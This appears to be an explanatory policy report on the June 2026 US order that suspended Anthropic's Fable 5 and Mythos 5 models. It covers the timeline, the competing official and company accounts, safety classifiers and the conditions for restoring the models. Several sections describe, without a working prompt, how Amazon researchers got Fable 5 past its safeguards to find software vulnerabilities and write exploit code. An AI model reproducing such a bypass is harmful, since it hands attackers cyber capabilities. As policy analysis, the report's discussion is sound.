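# Government Restrictions on Frontier AI Models Based on Safety Findings

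## What does it mean to restrict a model because of a safety finding?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, that it needed a government license before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

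Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. The term is relative, and Adam Conner calls it a moving benchmark in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique from the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group. Commerce acted after a safety finding, which is a technical result about what a model can do, how people can misuse it, or how safeguards against misuse fail. Its action was an access restriction, meaning a government order or request that limits who may offer or use a model. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*, the administration had never before ordered an AI company to restrict one of its models.

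### From finding to restriction

Restricting a model because of a safety finding takes several steps, and the first is for someone to find a problem. In the June case, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its protections, leading it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic is an interested party, and much of the public technical record comes from it.

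The finding then has to reach officials as a report, and detail can be lost. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, says the government had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic had to infer which written report the order was based on.

Next, an official judges that the result is serious enough to act on. Two bodies within the US Commerce Department have a stake in that judgment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for national security risks under voluntary agreements with their developers. (Its official page is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, because the federal government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".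 Terrill (2026) covers the change in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.) Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the UK's science and technology department, also tests frontier models. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee that the June order had gone through no interagency review and had needed none.

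A judgment has no legal force until officials put it into a legal instrument. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did this in a letter, in which he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The effect on users can be much wider than the instrument's scope. Anthropic's shutdown affected every customer, although the letter concerned foreign nationals.

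These steps are separate, and someone can accept one without accepting the next. Anthropic did not dispute that Amazon's technique worked, but it denied that a finding of that size justified recalling a model already used, by its own count, by hundreds of millions of people. The government did not base its judgment on the finding alone. A senior administration official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities, which had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). This argument has some merit, because an official who doubts how a company handled one flaw has reason to worry about how it will handle the next, and laboratory tests of the first flaw can't resolve that worry.

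### Three kinds of finding

Some findings concern a dangerous capability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and held it back from general release, having judged it too good at finding software vulnerabilities. A result like that tells officials what is at stake if the wrong person gets unhindered use of the model. It leaves open whether such a person can get that use, and whether the model would take them any further than the tools they already have. (Researchers call this difference capability gain, or uplift.)

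Test conditions add further uncertainty. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the developers themselves describe many of their tests as harmless stand-ins for real attacks. Scores also shift with noise and with scaffolding, the software built around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps. A test could overstate a model's abilities, since a model that does well may still fail against a defended network, or understate them, since a skilled attacker may improve the model's performance by building better tools around it.

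The Amazon report was a different kind of finding, that a model's safeguards can fail. Safeguards are measures meant to stop misuse, and a successful bypass shows that a particular prompt gets past them. How much this matters depends on what the safeguards were blocking and whether the bypass gives access to it. As the Center for AI Safety described the government's case, Anthropic itself had judged the version of the model without strict safeguards too risky for the public, so if Fable 5's safeguards are easy to bypass, Fable 5 could pose a comparable national security risk. Anthropic replied that the bypass had not given access to dangerous capabilities, since weaker models already on the market could find the same flaws. Both arguments rely on a capability finding as well as the bypass, because they depend on what the model does once its safeguards are bypassed.

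Observed misuse is evidence from outside the laboratory. RUSI cites a case from late 2025, reported by Anthropic, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model and its own scaffolding to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Such a case is closer to evidence of harm than any test result. By itself, however, it does not show how many of the targets became victims, how much of the work the model did, or whether another model would have served as well. Outsiders also depend heavily on the provider for such evidence, because the provider holds the records of use. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data from Fable 5, partly so that it can investigate jailbreaks.

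A lack of observed misuse proves little soon after a model's release. Anthropic said on June 12 that nobody had told it of a worrying bypass that led to a harmful result, but it had released Fable 5 only three days earlier. A government might act on the other kinds of finding mainly because, if it waits for misuse, some of the damage will already have happened.

### Safeguards, classifiers and jailbreaks

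Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Deciding who gets a model is itself a safeguard. Developers also train the model to decline dangerous requests, and they review past use for patterns of abuse. Anthropic expects each safeguard to fail sometimes and relies on the combination, an approach security engineers call defense in depth.

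The layer that mattered most in June was the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs during a conversation and blocks the ones that look harmful. A request to build a chain of software exploits is plainly dangerous, but a request to find the vulnerabilities in a piece of code is ambiguous, because the code's owner and an attacker might use the same words. Fable 5's classifiers block it anyway. Anthropic also sets them to block some requests that are probably innocent, which it calls a safety margin, and it made that margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

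Safeguards with a wide safety margin also restrict ordinary users. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also flags more harmless coding and debugging work than the old classifier did. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behavior, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful tasks, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each task. Anthropic also distinguishes narrow jailbreaks that reach something harmful from minor ones that only get into the safety margin, and it classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30 as minor. Because Anthropic sets the margin itself, this classification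 is not an independent measure of risk. The company has begun drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

Before launch, Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said that none of them found a universal jailbreak, but it expected that somebody eventually would, and it suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant. If that is right, every frontier model will eventually be jailbroken, so a government cannot choose which models to restrict based only on whether someone has jailbroken them. An official could also conclude that, if safeguards will eventually fail, access to a model should perhaps depend on what it can do without them.

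### Hosted access and published weights

A government's ability to act on a safety finding depends a good deal on how people access the model. A model's weights are the very large set of numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Most users of Fable 5 have only hosted access. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it, the user sends a prompt over the internet and receives an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The weights stay on servers run by the provider or its cloud partners, so the provider can end everyone's use by no longer answering prompts. Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. and announced the shutdown the same day.

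Users keep the outputs they have saved from a model after it is switched off. A rival developer that has collected enough of the model's answers can still use them to train its own model, a technique called distillation.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and then cannot switch the models off. Four days after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released such a model, GLM-5.2. CAISI has since assessed it, but nobody could recall the copies, whatever the assessors found. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The journalist Tony Peng, quoted in Tech Policy Press, doubts that a US ban would achieve much, because published weights are "shared globally in minutes"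 and only law-abiding companies and researchers would obey. The article quoting him compares this to an old argument against gun control and holds that dangerous open models still need restricting. Either way, a finding about an open model is most useful before the weights are published. A finding about a hosted model stays useful for as long as the model is on offer, which may help explain why the first order of this kind applied to a hosted one.

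### Forms of restriction

A government that decides to act can ask for anything from a repair to removal. From mildest to strictest, the main forms are these:

1. A required fix. The provider may go on offering the model, or start again, once it has repaired a weakness. Anthropic built its new classifier in close work with the government before the June controls came off, although by then the model was already offline.
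2. A staged release. The public gets the model in steps, with time at each step to look for trouble. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did this by its own choice in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model.
3. Approved customers only. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the US government had asked it to, and it told the government who they were. News that the administration had cleared a broad launch came on July 8. Also on June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
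4. A license requirement. The provider must apply for permission and wait for an answer before it gives access to anyone the rule covers.
5. Withdrawal. The provider takes the model away from everybody.

The ranking is rough, since a withdrawal of a few days might disrupt users less than a list of approved customers that lasts a year. A measure can also become stricter in practice. In June, Commerce imposed a license requirement, but Anthropic could not sort its users, so the result was a withdrawal. The government can also request any of these measures instead of ordering it. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, but Conner argues that after what happened to Anthropic, such cooperation is voluntary "in name only".

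The license requirement comes from trade law. An export license is a government document that permits one specific export transaction (International Trade Administration, *U.S. Export Licenses*). About 95 percent of the items exported from the United States don't need one. Whether an item does depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for, and exporters are responsible for working this out (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020). The rules cover software and technology as well as goods, and they count some releases of technology to foreigners inside the United States as exports. BIS can also tell a single company, in what lawyers call an is-informed letter, that certain transactions now need a license. The June letter was an is-informed letter. Such a letter doesn't formally ban the transactions, but it has the effect of a ban until the company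 gets a license. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had never before applied these controls to AI models and to providing access to them. Lawyers disagree about whether a foreigner who reads a hosted model's answer has received an export.

The phrase "developer access" is often used in writing about these measures, and it has two meanings. It can mean the freedom of a company such as Anthropic to offer the model it has built, or the ability of outside developers to build on that model by having their own software send requests to it. An order that stops the company from offering the model also cuts off the outside developers, though nobody has found anything wrong with their products. Hengesbaugh's *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models* advised companies to plan for models becoming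 unavailable and, where they can afford it, to spread their work over several. Hengesbaugh also conceded that outsiders could not know with certainty how serious the reported exploit was. A partial restriction would create different work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish the nationality of the people who use their AI tools.

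## What happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026?

Anthropic released both models on June 9. It made Fable 5 available to the public and said in its launch post that the safeguards were triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. Mythos 5, which had lighter safeguards, was released through Project Glasswing, a program that lets selected organisations look for security flaws in their own software before attackers do.

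Glasswing had already strained Anthropic's relations with Washington. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the programme began with 12 American partners in April and then added about 40 more. The administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 others, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over a similar case, a couple of weeks before the June order. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that Anthropic had cut off a global telecom company's access without any such threat.

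Officials had seen Fable 5 before the public did, but accounts differ on whether they agreed to the launch. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government the June 9 launch date several times and heard no objection. Anthropic itself claimed explicit approval. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times article reprinted in The Irish Times, cites people close to the matter who said agencies within the Commerce Department had approved the launch. No official has publicly confirmed this, and the June 2 executive order gave the government no way to stop a release.

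### A warning from Amazon

Within two days of the launch, Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic first. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. This account comes from two people familiar with Amazon who spoke to Herrera and Nolan. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models.

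Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) gives a different account. According to a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. If that is right, the government was already looking for problems with Fable 5. Amazon has declined to describe the conversations.

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so its warning appeared to go against its own interests. Fortune (2026) said the charitable explanation was that what the researchers saw really did unnerve them, though some analysts were more cynical. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which did not name them.

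### Friday, June 12

Senior officials, including Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, met on Friday morning to discuss the model, then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Officials told Politico they had heard he was at a wellness retreat, a claim Anthropic called "absolutely false". A person close to the company said officials first asked for Amodei around noon and had him on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes, and that Anthropic offered other senior leaders in the meantime.

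An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" it did not specify. Amodei eventually joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials. He argued that the bypass was specific and did not carry the risk of a broad jailbreak, but Cairncross and Bessent were not persuaded. A White House official told Politico that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt it had "proof". The officials urged Amodei to pull the model voluntarily and work with them on a fix. He asked for more time and information but would not commit to pulling it, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

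A senior White House official later said that the administration resorted to export controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic replied that there had been no begging and no asking, just a deadline. The timing is partly consistent with both accounts. The 90-minute deadline, set at 1 p.m., expired at 2:30, and the letter came almost three hours later, so the two sides had time to keep talking. Before sending the letter, officials also told Anthropic that export rules were coming. But one official's claim that the administration had spent hours "early Friday" on persuasion is hard to reconcile with a first request for Amodei around noon.

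The letter restricted foreigners, but officials wanted the models offline for everyone. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official described two calls between Lutnick and Amodei that day. Lutnick made the first at President Trump's direction, saying that the problem needed fixing fast and that a letter was on its way. Amodei called back that night after realising that the letter in effect meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick confirmed that this was the goal.

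### The first letter

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Until further notice, he wrote, the company had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model, according to the copy quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* sets out what that covered:

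- sending a model out of the United States
- sending it from one foreign country to another
- passing it on within a single foreign country
- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees

Anthropic could apply through the Bureau of Industry and Security's online portal. The requirement would last until a later letter revised or rescinded it.

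Lutnick invoked the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a regulation on military-intelligence uses of American technology. Some websites wrongly cite 10 USC 3252, a military procurement law, as the authority. He wrote that the models might reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story. Bloomberg, which also had a copy, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. The two reports are compatible because Lutnick named a type of risk but offered no facts to show that these models posed it. Harvard Law Review points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

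By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to both models, though Anthropic's other models stayed online. The order also applied to many of the Anthropic employees who needed to work on Fable 5, since much of the staff is foreign-born. Abroad, it cut off users who had no part in the dispute. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that, according to the British MP Al Carns, hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5.

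### Two accounts of the same afternoon

The public learned the government's case mainly from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar who still co-chaired the President's science advisory council. On June 13 he posted a secondhand account on X, which he introduced as what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government.

Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had tested Fable 5 and bypassed the guardrails that separate it from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the export control after he refused. Sacks added that Anthropic itself had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon must be considered serious, according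 to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*.

This is the government's best argument, because it relies on Anthropic's own warnings. Officials had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to a nuclear bomb, and one said they were baffled that he would not take the system down over a known weakness. A company with such views could reasonably pause first and argue afterwards. In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, a blog post that harshly criticizes the administration, even thezvi concedes that Anthropic should have taken the model down once it was clear that officials would not budge.

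On the evening of the order, Anthropic responded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak and that Lutnick's letter gave no specifics. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. It called the affair a misunderstanding. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had ever refused to resolve the issue.

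Both sides accept that someone bypassed a safeguard, that officials wanted the model withdrawn, and that Anthropic kept it running until the letter came. They disagree about how serious the bypass was and whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond.

Four members of the House from both parties wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask when the government had first raised its concern, whether it had asked the company to pause or repair the model before the formal order, and whether it had shared the facts behind its concern (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They requested answers by June 26. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, testified in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global reported. He may well be right, but the company never saw the evaluation, so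 it had nothing to answer or repair. Almost everything the public knows about the warning comes from unnamed people on one side or the other. By their accounts, Anthropic had a few hours' notice at most and received nothing in writing.

The White House may also have acted for a reason that neither account mentions. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes a single unnamed source who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls. The suspicion would fit the letter's language about foreign military intelligence better than Amazon's report does. But nobody has said publicly which group it was or how it got in, and the story may be a garbled version of the earlier trouble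 over the telecom company.

### From shutdown to release

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce Department officials the next day. By Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan, the talks had reached an impasse.

Uncertainty about what the government wanted may have been part of the difficulty. Some press accounts reported that officials insisted on guardrails nobody could bypass. Many security experts consider that impossible, so such a demand would have kept Fable 5 offline indefinitely. But a US official told the Financial Times that patching the one jailbreak, which is an engineering task, could end the standoff.

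The government ended up closer to accepting a patch, though it did not accept the first one. A US official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to show it had already solved the problem and was only fine-tuning. CAISI and the NSA judged the changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more. As the talks grew more technical, Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, took a larger part. He could discuss in detail with government specialists how the models behave under stress. Both models were still offline on the evening of June 18, although some websites report that access returned that day.

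In his second letter, dated June 26 and addressed to Brown, Lutnick wrote that the work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Everyone else still had no access to Mythos 5, and the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. Lutnick also reserved the right to alter the list "at any time", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

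Oddly, this meant selected organisations could again use the version with fewer safeguards, while the public could not use the more heavily guarded one. That makes sense if the government cared about who held the model, because an approved bank or agency is a known user, whereas Fable 5 had been open to anyone with an account.

The third letter, dated June 30, ended the controls on both models. Lutnick based the decision on the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, a phrase he posted on X that also appears in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means a product reaching someone who should not have it. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, but Anthropic was still arranging wider access to Mythos 5 with the government after the license requirement ended.

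Foreign nationals regained access to Fable 5 along with everyone else, so the government did not ultimately insist on excluding them. That supports Lutnick's reported remark that the aim had been a general takedown. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported on June 30 that it was still unclear what technical or policy changes had satisfied Commerce.

### What Anthropic promised in return

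In his June 30 letter, which Reuters saw and DW summarised, Lutnick named three commitments by Anthropic. He wrote that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet them or if circumstances changed. The commitments are therefore conditions in practice, although he withdrew the controls outright instead of issuing a license with terms attached.

Anthropic published its own list of four items on the same day. It said that some were work it was already doing and others were new proposals, but did not say which were which. Readers can roughly sort them using Anthropic's descriptions of its earlier work.

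| Commitment | Where it appears | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and address security risks proactively | June 30 letter | Condition; Anthropic already monitored for misuse |
| Work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models | June 30 letter, and in similar terms on June 26 | Condition; continues about ten weeks of earlier work on policy |
| Report malicious activity to the government | June 30 letter | Condition |
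| Give officials expanded early access to major new models and their safeguards | Anthropic's list | Extends nearly two years of testing before release |
| Tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and let them test the new safeguards | Anthropic's list | Overlaps with the reporting condition |
| Provide staff and computing power for joint research | Anthropic's list | Larger version of existing work |
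| Help develop a shared, voluntary standard for the industry | Anthropic's list | Proposal, with no date attached |

The most important condition was probably the repair itself, although it is not among the three reported commitments. Anthropic had to train the new classifier described earlier and satisfy CAISI and the NSA before the agencies approved the release. The written conditions are looser. For example, the promise to cooperate on protocols for future models includes no specific actions or deadlines, so Commerce would have wide latitude to decide that Anthropic had broken it.

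Anthropic announced other measures in the same post, including a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock and a program for outside researchers to submit them. No published account of the letters describes these measures as conditions.

### Was it retaliation?

Many observers suspected that the jailbreak was a pretext, because the administration and Anthropic had been fighting for months. The Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and on March 3 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had never put on an American business. Anthropic has challenged the designation in court.

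Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged the suspicion. After the June order, he wrote on X that his department had thrown Anthropic out of its building "forever", and that "every passing day proves why that was the right move". Another administration official told Axios, "They screwed us." The administration also took offence at Anthropic's choice of an outside cybersecurity expert, whom it regarded as a "radical Democrat". The order did not cover OpenAI's models, which Anthropic said could do the same things.

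Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, said he could not tell whether the decision was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also found the motive hard to tell, given the government's already fraught relationship with Anthropic. It also called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for danger. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged that the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear.

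The evidence that the order was payback for the Pentagon dispute is weaker than it first looks. Hegseth was pleased with the order, but Commerce issued it, and no account of the June 12 calls lists him as a participant. Two of the officials at Friday's meeting, Bessent and Wiles, had worked to bring Anthropic back into favour after the Pentagon fight. The complaint "They screwed us" was about a second chance that officials felt Anthropic had wasted, not the earlier dispute over weapons and surveillance. Sacks and a White House official both denied any link to that dispute, though they would have done so even if there were one. But none of the reported terms for lifting the controls gave the Pentagon anything it had asked for.

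Officials told Axios that they had singled out one company because no other model on the market reached Mythos's level, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the administration. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. This fits the officials' explanation, but it was a request rather than an order, and by then the administration was under heavy criticism for treating one company differently.

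The Washington Post reported that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls on Anthropic before Fable 5 came out. If the report is right, security officials were worried before Amazon said anything, which counts against spite as the motive. The jailbreak would then have given them an opportunity to take a step some of them already wanted. The report relied on anonymous sources, and Gizmodo pointed out that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the newspaper.

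Officials seem more likely to have acted because they had stopped trusting Anthropic than because they wanted to punish it for the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic's poor relations with the White House probably mattered too, since a company on better terms might have got more than 90 minutes. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, if perfect jailbreak resistance proved impossible, the solution might be a change of attitude, after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Other developers could not test their models against that standard.

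## Did the evidence support the June directive?

Outsiders can't easily judge whether Anthropic deserved officials' trust, but several people have examined the technical claim in Amazon's report. They agree that Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. No published evidence shows that the researchers reached the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous. The government may have such evidence but has not released any.

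### What Amazon's researchers showed

Amazon has not published its report. The fullest description comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who read a copy that Anthropic gave her. Her account, Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, says that the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request, but the researchers found a way around the refusal.

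The model then found flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from finding and, by Anthropic's account, wrote exploit code for one of them. In Moussouris's milder account, the researchers turned the model's output into scripts for testing repairs, which took several manual steps. Both descriptions may refer to the same code, because one way to test a repair is to check whether an attack on the flaw still works. But the amount of manual work matters, because a model that writes a working exploit unaided helps an attacker more than one whose output an expert has to finish.

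Known flaws are a sensible choice for testing safeguards because researchers can tell at once whether the model has found the right flaw. They are less useful for measuring danger, because an attacker gains most from flaws that nobody has found yet, and a model may have read about the catalogued ones during training. The model could not have read about the planted flaws, but there is no public account of how hard they were to find.

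Anthropic's June 12 statement did not mention the exploit code, which the company first mentioned in its June 30 post. The omission matters because Anthropic classes developing exploits as high-risk and says it blocks the model from generating them automatically. This classification comes from a list, published after Fable 5 came back, of what the model's classifiers should and should not block. The same list classes finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk, and fixing simple flaws as benign.

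Most of what the researchers obtained was harmless by Anthropic's standards, but the exploit demonstration looks like something the safeguards should have stopped. Anthropic describes the finding as a borderline case involving only routine defensive work. It may be right about the practical risk, since a demonstration against one known flaw falls far short of an attack on a defended network. But Anthropic published the list after the dispute, so it is weak evidence of where the company drew the line in June.

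### Could other models do the same?

Anthropic's main argument is that Fable 5 did nothing special. It gave the tasks from Amazon's report to other models, all of them less capable than Fable 5, and reported these results:

| Model | Developer | Named as finding the same vulnerabilities | Reproduced the exploit demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
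| Kimi K2.7 | Moonshot AI (China) | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | Not named | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | Not named | Yes |

Anthropic wrote that "many" models found the vulnerabilities and gave three as examples, so the models marked "not named" may also have found them. By contrast, it said that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit.

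If these results are accurate, Amazon's technique gave an attacker no capability on these tasks that GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 didn't already offer. According to Anthropic, an attacker using those models would not have needed a jailbreak to find the flaws. This is strong evidence that the outputs in the report were not a new danger, and it weakens the case for restricting Fable 5 but not the other two models.

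The comparison can't show how far the technique might go, because a task that Haiku 4.5 can do doesn't test what Fable 5 can do beyond it. Amazon may have unlocked only the model's ordinary skills, or it may have unlocked much more and then asked for something easy. Someone would have to try the technique on harder tasks to find out which. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. This is a fair description of the reported outputs, but it would need more evidence as a claim about the technique's limits.

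Anthropic has also not published success rates or said how much guidance each model received. A model that finds a flaw once in fifty attempts and one that finds it every time "could" both find it, but an attacker would need much more time with the first. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, and nobody outside the company has published a repeat of the test.

### The new classifier and the government's tests

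Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report over 99 percent of the time. When the classifier fails to block it, Anthropic says, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The block rate is little evidence of how well the classifier would stop variations on that technique or jailbreaks that nobody has reported.

Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false alarms in coding and debugging. Moussouris had warned in June that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did block the technique, but she was roughly right about the effect on defenders. She objects in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that coding and debugging are "the daily work of defense". She has no measurements either, so readers can't tell whether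 the new classifier interrupts one more session in a thousand or one in twenty.

The repair doesn't show that the original flaw was dangerous. Anthropic needed the government's approval to resume selling its product, so it had reason to build the classifier even if it thought the bypass was harmless.

The government's own testers might have settled the question, but the public knows their views only secondhand. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If CAISI's researchers do believe this of the old ones, they think highly of the safeguards whose failure led to the order. But a US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first round of changes inadequate.

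Both reports could be true, because safeguards can be stronger than any competitor's and still too weak for a model with Mythos's abilities. It is also possible that Anthropic's summary is more favorable than CAISI's findings were. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, administration officials had reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop making its evaluations public. The public therefore knows of CAISI's praise only through Anthropic, the company being tested.

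Commerce's statements give conclusions but no results. S&P Global reported that when a House member pressed Kessler on whether his bureau had analyzed the risks itself, he said assessment was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. He did not say what CAISI had found before the letter went out. The US official who spoke to Axios said the government ran its own tests once the problem clearly needed attention, but did not say whether that was before or after the order. Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with officials only the day before the letter, so any test of the bypass done before the order must have been quick.

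No NSA assessment is public. The closest thing is the White House official's remark about having "proof" after checking with the agency. Anthropic already concedes that the bypass worked, and the official did not say whether the proof showed anything more.

TechSpot reported a more dramatic story, that Mythos had broken into the NSA's classified systems. The story is doubtful, since IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* says other journalists have disproved it. Even a real break-in would have been evidence only of Mythos's abilities, and would not have shown whether Amazon's technique gave Fable 5's users those abilities.

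### What the outside experts had read

On June 14, a group of security professionals published an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who is now chief product officer at the AI security company Corridor, led the effort. Poireault (2026) reports in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* that the letter began with 54 signatories, including the chief executive of Sophos and the head of security at Zoom. SC Media reported that it had more than 100 within days.

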